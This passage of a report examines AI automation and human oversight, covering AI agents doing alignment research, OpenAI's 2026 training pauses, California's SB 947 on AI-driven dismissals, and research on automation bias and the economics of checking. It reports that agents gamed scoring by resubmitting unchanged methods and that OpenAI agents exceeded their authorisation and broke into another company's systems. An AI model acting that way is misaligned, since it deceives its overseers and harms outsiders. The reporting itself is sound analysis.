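For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The AI model cost roughly $4 an hour per agent, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

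The contest favoured the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the people could not. The winning agent method was also the best of about 150, and the top score among many noisy measurements tends to overstate a method's real quality. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison, and they add that researchers at leading laboratories might have done better.

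A fairer test of human guidance compared 30 runs that began from an experienced researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Agents in both groups could revise their methods, and the two groups performed about equally well. The researcher's idea gave no measurable benefit on a problem with a good benchmark, though agents in both groups had read the same research literature.

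A further experiment used Claude Sonnet 5 to prepare training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This suggests that the delay from safety work, which has been debated on LessWrong, may be short for failures that a test can detect. Harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could improve more slowly than capability.

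Many important questions have no such test. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, automated alignment research could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A company would then train the next model, wrongly believing it was safe.

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents in the experiment cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a luckier score. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the count excludes any cheating that the AI monitor missed.

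Alignment researchers are thus somewhat like the forty adjusters. Agents can do the parts of their job that can be clearly scored, which leaves people to choose what to measure and to judge work that no benchmark covers. Those decisions matter more than any single experiment, but they may occupy far fewer people. If those people lose the ability to judge the research themselves, they will have to rely on AI to assess whether AI is safe.

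### The pauses of 2026

On 20 July, people at OpenAI used their authority to shut down the service in which its models trained, and the company later restored it with more restrictions. The company also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety.

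OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models for eleven days in September, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of AI agents search its research environments for weaknesses, and it repaired those they found. Both pauses in training followed incidents in which AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised. In the July incident, agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

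Oversight in this case meant stopping the agents after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so being able to stop the agents did not prevent them from affecting outsiders.

Restricting one model also did little to slow the rest of the research. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on Astra, a new model, to more secure systems because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the training OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but use by other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

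This complicates the race models from LessWrong, in which a company that stops for safety loses time. A company that can move its computers to other work loses less, so it has less reason to avoid caution. But its pause also does less to slow AI development as a whole. OpenAI concludes that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what companies do with computing power that new controls free up.

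OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when to resume. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary industry-wide slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked for regulation and a slowdown. President Trump rejected new rules, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves safely (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

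### Outside evaluators and events since October

A company that decides for itself when to stop also holds most of the evidence about whether it should. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. The evaluators are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as Claude's share of the research, but their listed tasks do not include ordering a halt.

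Two reports of 5 November by METR, which evaluates AI systems, show what outsiders with extensive access can contribute. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

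In its other report, METR estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes these conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* and takes them as a sign that AI may soon improve itself with little human help. METR's conclusions do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's August statement, because METR compared two periods, while Anthropic compared research with and without AI. If AI caused just over half of a doubling, progress without AI would have run at nearly 1.5 times the old rate, and AI would have multiplied that rate by about 1.3. If AI caused the whole doubling, the multiplier would be 2.

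Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its broad conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. It had also criticised Anthropic openly in May, when it found that an earlier company report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026). The public gets a second opinion from people who have seen the evidence, but Anthropic decides how much anyone else may see.

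OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but barred its most advanced models from the internet, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Later that month, the outside safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, and the company's staff could then repair them.

In November Pachocki proposed a measure that companies could use to compare their progress. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports how well successive models predict the next piece of text, and argues that such figures could inform common safety standards. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Altman hoped the field would agree on common limits. Mowshowitz welcomes the disclosure but objects that the measure ignores later stages of training, and that companies'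 scores are hard to compare because their data differ and their models divide up text differently. Without a shared measure, a company that agreed to a limit could not easily tell whether its rivals were keeping to it.

### Which parts of agency held

People kept the authority to stop work, as when OpenAI's managers halted valuable training runs, and people at both companies still chose the direction of the research. Their power to correct individual pieces of work was less secure, since it increasingly depends on what automated monitors select. People's share of the work shrank quickly, but neither company's figures show what happened to researchers' pay.

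The Decoder reports that Anthropic believes it is following a scenario in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Human authority would survive, but far fewer people would hold it, and it would give no leverage to those the company no longer needed.

The laboratories' own staff still have unusual leverage because their resignations in protest can attract public attention that an insurance adjuster's would be unlikely to get. Ghaffary reports that Jacob Coxon helped to increase public anxiety about AI when he left Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

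Other employers also lack much of what made oversight possible at the laboratories. OpenAI can retrain its models, rebuild the systems they run in and move its computers to other work. An insurer that rents its agents may only be able to change their instructions or cancel the contract. The laboratories employ people who can tell good AI research from bad. That skill is scarce, and a firm may lose it once agents do its core work. A law can require a person to review decisions, as California's does for AI-driven dismissals, without ensuring that she has the knowledge or time to do it well.

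The laboratories also had reason to stop because their agents had threatened other people's computer systems, which exposed the companies to public anger and possible regulation. That reason would not protect an adjuster's job. OpenAI's pause was not a response to agents doing too much of its researchers' work, and the company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

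## California's law requiring human review of AI-driven dismissals

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, employers in the state may not rely solely on software to dismiss or discipline an employee. No other American state had such a law, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. This labour law works through technical oversight, so how well it protects employees depends on how well the human reviewer can spot mistakes in a system's output.

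### One wrong flag under the new law

Suppose the invented claims office is in California, and the insurer uses software to examine timecards. The software labels one of the forty adjusters chronically absent and recommends dismissing her, but she was on protected leave, which an employer may not punish her for taking. An article in the National Law Review (2026) illustrates the law with a similar case.

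SB 947 applies only to automated decision systems. The text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) defines these as computational processes, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, that produce a simplified output such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. A flag for chronic absence fits, and productivity scores and customer-rating systems could too, according to another National Law Review article. The law excludes spam filters, calculators, databases and tools that manage who may log in.

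An insurer that let the software send dismissal letters by itself would break the law by relying "solely" on it, even if every flag were correct. If the insurer "primarily relies" on the flag, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data behind the flag or other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the adjuster's work, peer reviews or witness interviews. If the insurer can't corroborate the flag, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the insurer may not use it to punish the adjuster.

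A reviewer who opens the adjuster's personnel file will find the approved leave, and the insurer will have to drop the flag. But the law also lets the reviewer go back to the timecards, which show the same absences that led the software to flag the adjuster wrongly. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) reports that reviewers must bring their own evidence, but the law's text doesn't require this.

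If the reviewer confirms the flag, the insurer must give the adjuster a separate, plain-language notice when it tells her she is dismissed. The notice must state that the insurer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. It must name someone she can contact and state that the insurer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It need not reveal what evidence the reviewer used. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her data. If the description lists her absences but not her leave, she can see what went wrong. But by then she is out of work, and SB 947 gives her no right of appeal within the company.

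This adjuster would probably have other legal claims, because the law already protected her leave and SB 947 also bars employers from using automated systems to violate labour law. A colleague whom the software wrongly rated as slow might have no such claim, because most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

The state's labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce SB 947, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees. The law itself gives employees no right to sue, although the National Law Review expects some to try under a separate California statute that lets workers enforce the labour code.

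### When an employer "primarily relies" on software

SB 947 does not define "primarily relies", and the National Law Review expects litigation over the phrase. Suppose a manager reads the flag on the adjuster, glances at two of her old evaluations and dismisses her. The manager could claim that the flag was one factor among several. If a court agreed, the insurer would not have to corroborate the flag, give her notice or describe her data.

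The law makes this defence harder to use by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But the adjuster may never learn that software was involved, because an insurer that thinks it only partly relied on the flag will not send her a notice. The burden shift will therefore help most where the labour commissioner investigates or someone inside the company reveals that the software was used.

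### What California dropped after the 2025 veto

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025) covered contractors as well as employees. It would have required employers to notify affected workers at least 30 days before first using an automated system to decide matters such as pay, schedules, promotion or dismissal. Employers that used such a system in hiring would also have had to tell job applicants. The bill would have required human review only for discipline, dismissal and "deactivation" (cutting off a worker's access to an app). For hiring and promotion, it relied mainly on notice.

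The governor agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. But in his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as a system's main input, because ratings can help an employer reward good work. *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* (Elletson, 2025) reports that he first wanted to see how well new privacy regulations worked.

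McNerney returned with SB 947 in February 2026, and legislators amended it eight times by late August, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026). The March draft, described in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), did not require advance notice but was stricter than SB 7 in other ways. Legislators later removed most of the stricter provisions.

| | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (March 2026 draft) | SB 947 (signed) |
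|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Advance notice | At least 30 days | None | None |
| When a human must check | Employer relies primarily on the output | Output assists the decision in any way | Employer relies primarily on the output |
| What the human must do | Review the output and any other relevant information | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate from the system's data or other information |
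| Worker's access to data | Copy of 12 months' data | Copy of 12 months' data, plus the corroborating evidence | Description of the data |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Banned | Allowed |
| Worker's own right to sue | None | Yes | None |

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both bills. It called SB 7's approach "sweeping" in CalChamber (2025). Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI* reports that it also objected to the bill treating contractors like employees. The Chamber and its allies argued that the March draft of SB 947 would require employers to conduct a full investigation whether software contributed 1% or 99% of a decision. They expected costly lawsuits over small mistakes and feared that the bill would discourage tools that could reduce bias. Uber and Lyft added that California already had rules on how companies deactivate drivers.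 The signed law met many of these objections by restoring "primarily", leaving out contractors and removing the right to sue.

The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20% let it make final decisions without human input, which would be 12% of all managers. One of the federation's main examples was Amazon Flex, whose drivers deliver parcels as independent contractors. According to the federation, the app penalises them for traffic jams and locked gates, and late deliveries can lead to automated dismissal. The final law does not protect these drivers because they are not employees. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) also notes the loss of protection for gig workers. The federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, nevertheless welcomed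 the law as an example for other states. Newsom presented it as a way to put people at the centre as AI changes work.

SB 947 is stricter than SB 7 in that it forbids an employer from acting on an output that the reviewer thinks is wrong. SB 7 required the reviewer to look at the output and gather other relevant information "if any", but had no such ban. SB 947 also allows a union contract to waive the law explicitly, provided that the contract sets pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management.

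Ibrahim Diallo's case, which the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement recounts from a BBC report, shows why the power to stop a system matters. Diallo's entry pass stopped working, the company's systems locked him out, and security guards escorted him from the building. The company had laid off his previous manager, who had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. His current manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the cause, and Diallo lost his pay for that time. SB 947 might not have helped him, because it excludes tools that manage identity and access and does not cover contractors.

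### What European law requires of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also relies on human oversight, but it is mainly a product-safety law. It treats several uses of AI in employment as high-risk, including recruitment, promotion, dismissal, task allocation based on personal traits or behaviour, and performance monitoring. It therefore covers much of what California dropped with SB 7.

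Article 14 requires the company that develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The developer must enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong.

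Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. California has no comparable requirement for reviewers. The insurer could choose a junior clerk who has never handled a leave request, or the manager who bought the software. SB 947 also does not set a minimum review time for each file.

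The European articles are weaker on individual decisions because they require a capable overseer who can override a system, but not a person who corroborates every dismissal. Article 14 requires two people to confirm a match separately only for certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical traits. Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but it lacks California's rule that an employer must discard an output it cannot corroborate.

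The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by safety rules, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The December 2027 date applies to employment systems and is five months after SB 947 takes effect. For now, the best evidence on how human reviewers will perform comes from experiments.

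### How well reviewers catch errors

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an early test with students in a simulated cockpit. All the students had accurate gauges, and half also had an automated aid that told them when to act. When the aid missed an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. The aid gave students a reason not to check the gauges, and when it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it in about two thirds of cases, although the gauges contradicted it.

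Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experienced reviewers, though less often than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the share fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

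Training in AI may not be enough either. Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that taught them to evaluate AI output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). One group received correct AI advice on six medical cases, while the other received advice with errors in three of the six. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. The trial was small, but it casts doubt on the idea that reviewers can resist automation bias simply because they know about it.

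*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) reports the experiment closest to a personnel decision. Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one racial group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. A company that had a human review a biased system's recommendations could therefore end up with nearly the same bias, along with a record of human approval.

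How an employer organises the work also affects reviewers. Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people AI suggestions to check in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct any error they reported accepted more wrong suggestions than those who did not. Financial rewards for accuracy had no consistent effect, while participants sceptical of AI found errors more reliably. A similar problem could arise under SB 947 if a reviewer can confirm a flag with one click but has to write a report to reject it.

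More recent work with chatbots supports the same conclusion. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning problems and an optional AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Across three experiments with 1,372 participants, people consulted the assistant on more than half of the problems. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Incentives and immediate feedback improved performance in a later experiment, but wrong answers from the assistant still lowered it.

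*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI. This shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks that required a decision. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people alone outperformed AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when AI alone outperformed people.

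These results suggest that a reviewer helps most when she is better than the system at the judgement in question. An adjuster's manager, who knows why the adjuster was away, may well be better than timecard software, but a reviewer at head office who has only the timecards probably isn't. The results do not mean that California should let software dismiss people by itself, because the experiments mostly measured accuracy, and a dismissed employee may also want someone who can listen to her and answer for the decision.

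### Green's objection and the case for separate evidence

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that laws should stop relying on human overseers as a default safeguard. He examined 41 policies and found two main flaws. First, people are generally unable to do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift blame onto the employees who review the output. Green considers bans on "solely" automated decisions especially weak, since an organisation can comply by adding a person who changes nothing.

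Green would put the burden on the institution instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its planned oversight works, before adopting one. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Green wrote about governments, but his argument applies easily to the insurer, which may use SB 947's notice to assure the adjuster that a human confirmed her dismissal, even if the reviewer spent ninety seconds on it.

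Supporters of SB 947 can reply that a reviewer who must corroborate a flag needs a positive reason to believe it, and can't approve it merely because they found no fault in it. The unions emphasised "independent corroboration" when they argued for the bill. If the reviewer has to check the adjuster's leave records, a fact missing from the timecards no longer leads automatically to a wrong dismissal.

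*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) supports this reply with evidence from call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A software fault had given some families wrong risk scores. The workers did not know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They also had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could form their own view of a case.

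The reply therefore works best for a stricter law than the one California passed. The March draft required an independent investigation, as did the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in June. The signed law allows corroboration from the system's own data, so although a careful employer can still do what the call workers did, the law also lets employers do little more than approve the system's output.

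### A thousand flagged workers

Suppose a large employer's software flags 1,000 workers in a year for some offence, and 100 of the flags are wrong. Without review, the employer wrongly punishes 100 people. If a reviewer catches 60% of the wrong flags, the employer still wrongly punishes 40. The 60% is an assumption, and a fairly generous one. If reviewers caught wrong flags as often as the radiologists overcame wrong suggestions, the employer would wrongly punish about 54 to 80 people.

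A reviewer could catch many more wrong flags if she had evidence the software didn't have. Suppose 70 of the 100 wrong flags arise because the software lacks a fact, such as approved leave that another department recorded. The other 30 arise from errors visible in the timecards, such as a day the software counted twice. A reviewer who sees only the timecards can catch at most 30 wrong flags, so she can't reach 60%. If she also has the leave records and catches 90% of the missing facts (63) and 60% of the visible errors (18), she clears 81 people and leaves 19 wrongly flagged.

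The order in which the reviewer works also matters. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested 199 people on a food task with AI recommendations. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the recommendation, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These people followed wrong recommendations less often than those who immediately received a recommendation with an explanation. They also liked the process less, so an employer may be tempted to abandon it. In the claims office, the reviewer could look at the adjuster's attendance and leave, write down whether she sees a problem, and only then open the flag.

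A second reviewer would help if the two reviewers made different mistakes. If each independently missed 40% of the wrong flags, both would miss 16%, and the employer would wrongly punish 16 people instead of 40. But if both read the same incomplete file, they would tend to miss the same cases, and the number wrongly punished could stay close to 40.

Spending half an hour on each file instead of ninety seconds would raise the time needed to review 1,000 files from 25 hours to 500. At $60 an hour, the cost would rise from $1,500 to $30,000. If the extra time raised the share of wrong flags the reviewer catches from 60% to 90%, it would spare another 30 people from mistaken dismissal, at $950 each. That is a small cost compared with the harm of losing a job, but the employer pays for the review while the worker bears most of the harm from a mistake. The $500 penalty does little to change this,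 because an employer can follow the required procedure and still reach the wrong result.

An employer also needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch, and it can't tell this from the number of rejections. If 100 of 1,000 people are wrongly flagged, a reviewer who clears 60 of them, and nobody else, rejects 6% of the files. A careless reviewer who rejects 60 files at random has the same rejection rate but would clear, on average, only six of the wrongly flagged people. The employer could measure how many errors reviewers catch by mixing in files it knows to be wrong. If it planted 50 such files and a reviewer cleared 30, it could estimate that the reviewer catches roughly 60% of errors. Repeating the test would also show whether reviewers were losing their skill. SB 947 doesn't require such a test, but Green's proposal would require evidence of this kind before the system went into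 use.

Green's worry about legitimacy would outweigh the benefit of review if having a reviewer encouraged the employer to flag far more workers. In the same example, a 60% catch rate reduces the number of wrongly punished workers from 100 to 40 if the number of flags stays the same. If the employer flagged 2,500 workers with the same share of errors, 250 flags would be wrong and 100 workers would be wrongly punished even after review, as many as with the original number of flags and no review. Nobody has shown that oversight laws increase the use of such systems this much. A labour commissioner could find out by collecting the number of flags as well as the number of reviews.

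### Decisions the law leaves to the employer

SB 947 restricts how an employer may use software to dismiss or discipline an employee, but it doesn't stop the employer from eliminating the employee's job. A careful reviewer could notice that the adjuster had been on leave and clear her, and the insurer could still eliminate her job a month later because AI agents can settle the claims. If managers made that decision for business reasons, without relying on a system's output about her, SB 947 would not require anyone to review it.

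The law would probably apply if the insurer decided to keep only five of the forty adjusters and relied mainly on software to choose them. A reviewer would have to corroborate the software's assessment of the adjusters it selected for dismissal. She might find that it had wrongly ranked one of them near the bottom, but if the insurer still kept only five, keeping that adjuster would mean dismissing another. A companion law, SB 951, requires employers to disclose in some mass-layoff notices that automation caused the job losses, according to the National Law Review, but it does not prevent the layoffs.

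## Checking AI's work as a scarce human skill

California's law on AI-driven dismissals relies on employers being able to find someone who can tell a right output from a wrong one. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the supply of such people will become the main limit on what an AI-driven economy can produce. AI makes work cheap, so the value of that work comes to depend on whether anyone can establish that it is right. This should give human checkers considerable leverage, but they also predict that AI will reduce the number of people able to check.

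### Two costs and the gap between them

The model treats the economy as a set of tasks, each with two costs. The cost to automate is what a firm pays to have AI do the task, and it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The verification cost is what it costs a person to establish that the result is right. Catalini and colleagues calculate it as the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the result is right and divided by the checker's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that code will not run, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good choice. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out.

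In the invented claims office, an adjuster can check a payment for a cracked windscreen in minutes, but it may take years to learn whether the insurer set aside enough money for a back injury. The model counts that whole wait as a cost, even if the adjuster spends only an hour on the file, because someone has to answer for the decision until the result is known.

A firm uses AI for a task when AI costs less than a worker. It has a person check the result when checking costs less than the firm's verification budget, which is the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two tests sort tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from the claims office.

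| | The firm can afford a check | The firm can't afford a check |
|---|---|---|
| AI is cheaper than a worker | Safe industrial zone: AI pays for windscreens and an adjuster looks over the results | Runaway risk zone: AI sets aside money for back injuries and nobody checks the sums |
| A worker is cheaper than AI | Human artisan zone: an adjuster inspects a burnt-out workshop and a colleague checks her report | Pure tacit zone: a manager judges how far to trust a client over the next ten years |

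The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. If these shares are 50% and 40%, the gap is 10 percentage points. In the simplest version of the model, doubling computing power doubles the share that AI can do, until it reaches 100%. One doubling would widen the gap to 60 points, even though people could still afford to check 40% of tasks.

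The gap can also hide a danger, because tasks that only people can do offset tasks that AI can do but people cannot affordably check. If AI could do half of all tasks and people could affordably check half, the gap would be zero. But if only 30% of tasks fell into both halves, AI would still do 20% of all tasks without an affordable check.

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI in the runaway risk zone anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. They call the resulting harm a "Trojan Horse" externality because the output looks sound when it arrives. Their examples include software that passes every test but contains a hidden security flaw. They have not measured the gap in any real economy. It widens in their model because they assume that computing power keeps growing while human experience has a ceiling, so the model describes a mechanism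 but cannot be used to estimate how large the problem will be.

### Why liability decides whether a firm checks

Suppose it costs $1 to have AI settle an insurance claim and $20 to have an adjuster check the settlement. Five percent of the settlements are wrong, and each wrong one costs somebody $1,000. An unchecked claim costs society $51 on average, $1 for the AI and $50 in expected losses. If the adjuster catches every error and can correct it at no further cost, a checked claim costs $21, so checking saves society an average of $30 a claim.

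The insurer's calculation is different because it may not bear the whole loss. If a claimant accepts too little and never finds out, she bears the loss. A check costs the insurer $20 and saves it only its share of the $50, so it will check only if it bears more than 40% of the loss.

Reviewers also miss errors. If the adjuster catches 60% of them, a check prevents $30 of expected loss instead of $50. Checking still lowers the cost to society from $51 to $41 a claim, but the insurer will now do it only if it bears more than two thirds of the loss. In general, the insurer will check only if its share of the loss exceeds the cost of a check divided by the expected loss the check prevents.

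Better AI can make the outcome worse. Suppose the insurer bears half of the loss and its adjusters catch every error. With the original system, it checks every claim, which costs society $21 a claim. Then the developer halves the error rate to 2.5%, so the expected loss falls to $25. A check would now pay for itself only if the insurer bore more than 80% of the loss, so the insurer stops checking, and each claim costs society $26, which is $5 more than before. Cheaper AI would not help either. If the price of a settlement fell from $1 to 10 cents, the insurer would save 90 cents whether it checked or not.

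Once the error rate falls below 2%, a check costs society more than the errors it prevents, so sufficiently good AI would end the problem. Until then, whether the insurer makes the checks that are worth making depends on its share of the loss.

Catalini and colleagues reach the same conclusion by arguing that a firm's verification budget rises when it has to pay for its failures. They expect firms to hire expert checkers in healthcare, finance and defence, where failure is expensive, and to do without them where harm is thinly spread or slow to appear. They add that one firm's checks produce tools and precedents that help other firms, so each has a reason to leave the checking to others. They only sketch their treatment of liability and leave the full mathematics for a later version.

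### How the supply of checkers could shrink

People learn to judge work by doing it. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of this training the "Missing Junior Loop", which occurs when AI takes over the routine tasks on which beginners used to learn. In their simplified equation, routine work and deliberate practice add to a stock of human experience each year, while a fixed fraction of it fades. The stock settles where gains equal losses, at a level equal to the yearly amount of work and practice divided by the fraction that fades.

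Suppose the claims office has 40 units of experience. A tenth of it fades each year as people retire or forget, and routine work adds 4 units, so the stock is stable. Then AI takes over three quarters of the routine work. Only 1 unit a year now comes in, and the stock starts to fall towards 10. It falls slowly, to about 28 units after five years and 21 after ten.

The cost of a check rises as experience falls, so in this example the $20 check costs about $28 after five years and $38 after ten. With the original error rate, and adjusters who catch every error, the insurer would check only if it bore at least 57% of the loss after five years and 76% after ten. After about sixteen years a check would cost $50, as much as the errors it prevents, and even an insurer that bore the whole loss would stop checking. The example assumes that AI doesn't improve and that nobody arranges other ways for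 people to practise. The slow rise in cost suggests that a firm could automate its junior work and notice nothing wrong for several years, because people trained under the old arrangement would still be there to check.

Experts may also reduce the demand for their own skills. When an adjuster corrects an agent's estimate, the insurer can record the correction and a developer can train the next agent on it. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". The adjuster keeps her knowledge, but fewer claims require it, and a beginner has less reason to spend years acquiring it. Experts as a group might gain by refusing to share what they know. The economists compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which any expert who refuses loses the fee to a colleague who accepts.

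This seems too pessimistic for a single workplace. The Anthropic interviews showed that reluctant experts can stall automation, and forty adjusters who know one another can agree on terms for sharing their knowledge. Adjusters at competing insurers around the world would find it much harder to agree, and a developer may need the knowledge of only some of them.

The model's core version keeps the wage fixed, so a more experienced checker always costs less per check. In an extension, experts become so scarce that their pay rises faster than their speed. An adjuster who works twice as fast as a colleague but earns three times as much costs 50% more per check. Training more people would then both add experience and hold down the premium that firms pay for it.

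### Whether fewer beginners are getting a start

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known evidence on entry-level jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take over. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. In July 2025, this shortfall was 15%.

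Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall, and total employment at these firms grew. Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people mostly use it to complement their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This pattern fits the Missing Junior Loop well, because firms kept the people who could already judge the work and hired fewer who might have learned to.

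Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, but they do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It fell to 9.1 points when they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with a degree, and to 8.0 points when they also adjusted for remote work and interest rates. The last estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. Education might be the real explanation, or it might be the channel through which AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from textbooks. Part of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT's release, and national surveys show a smaller gap.

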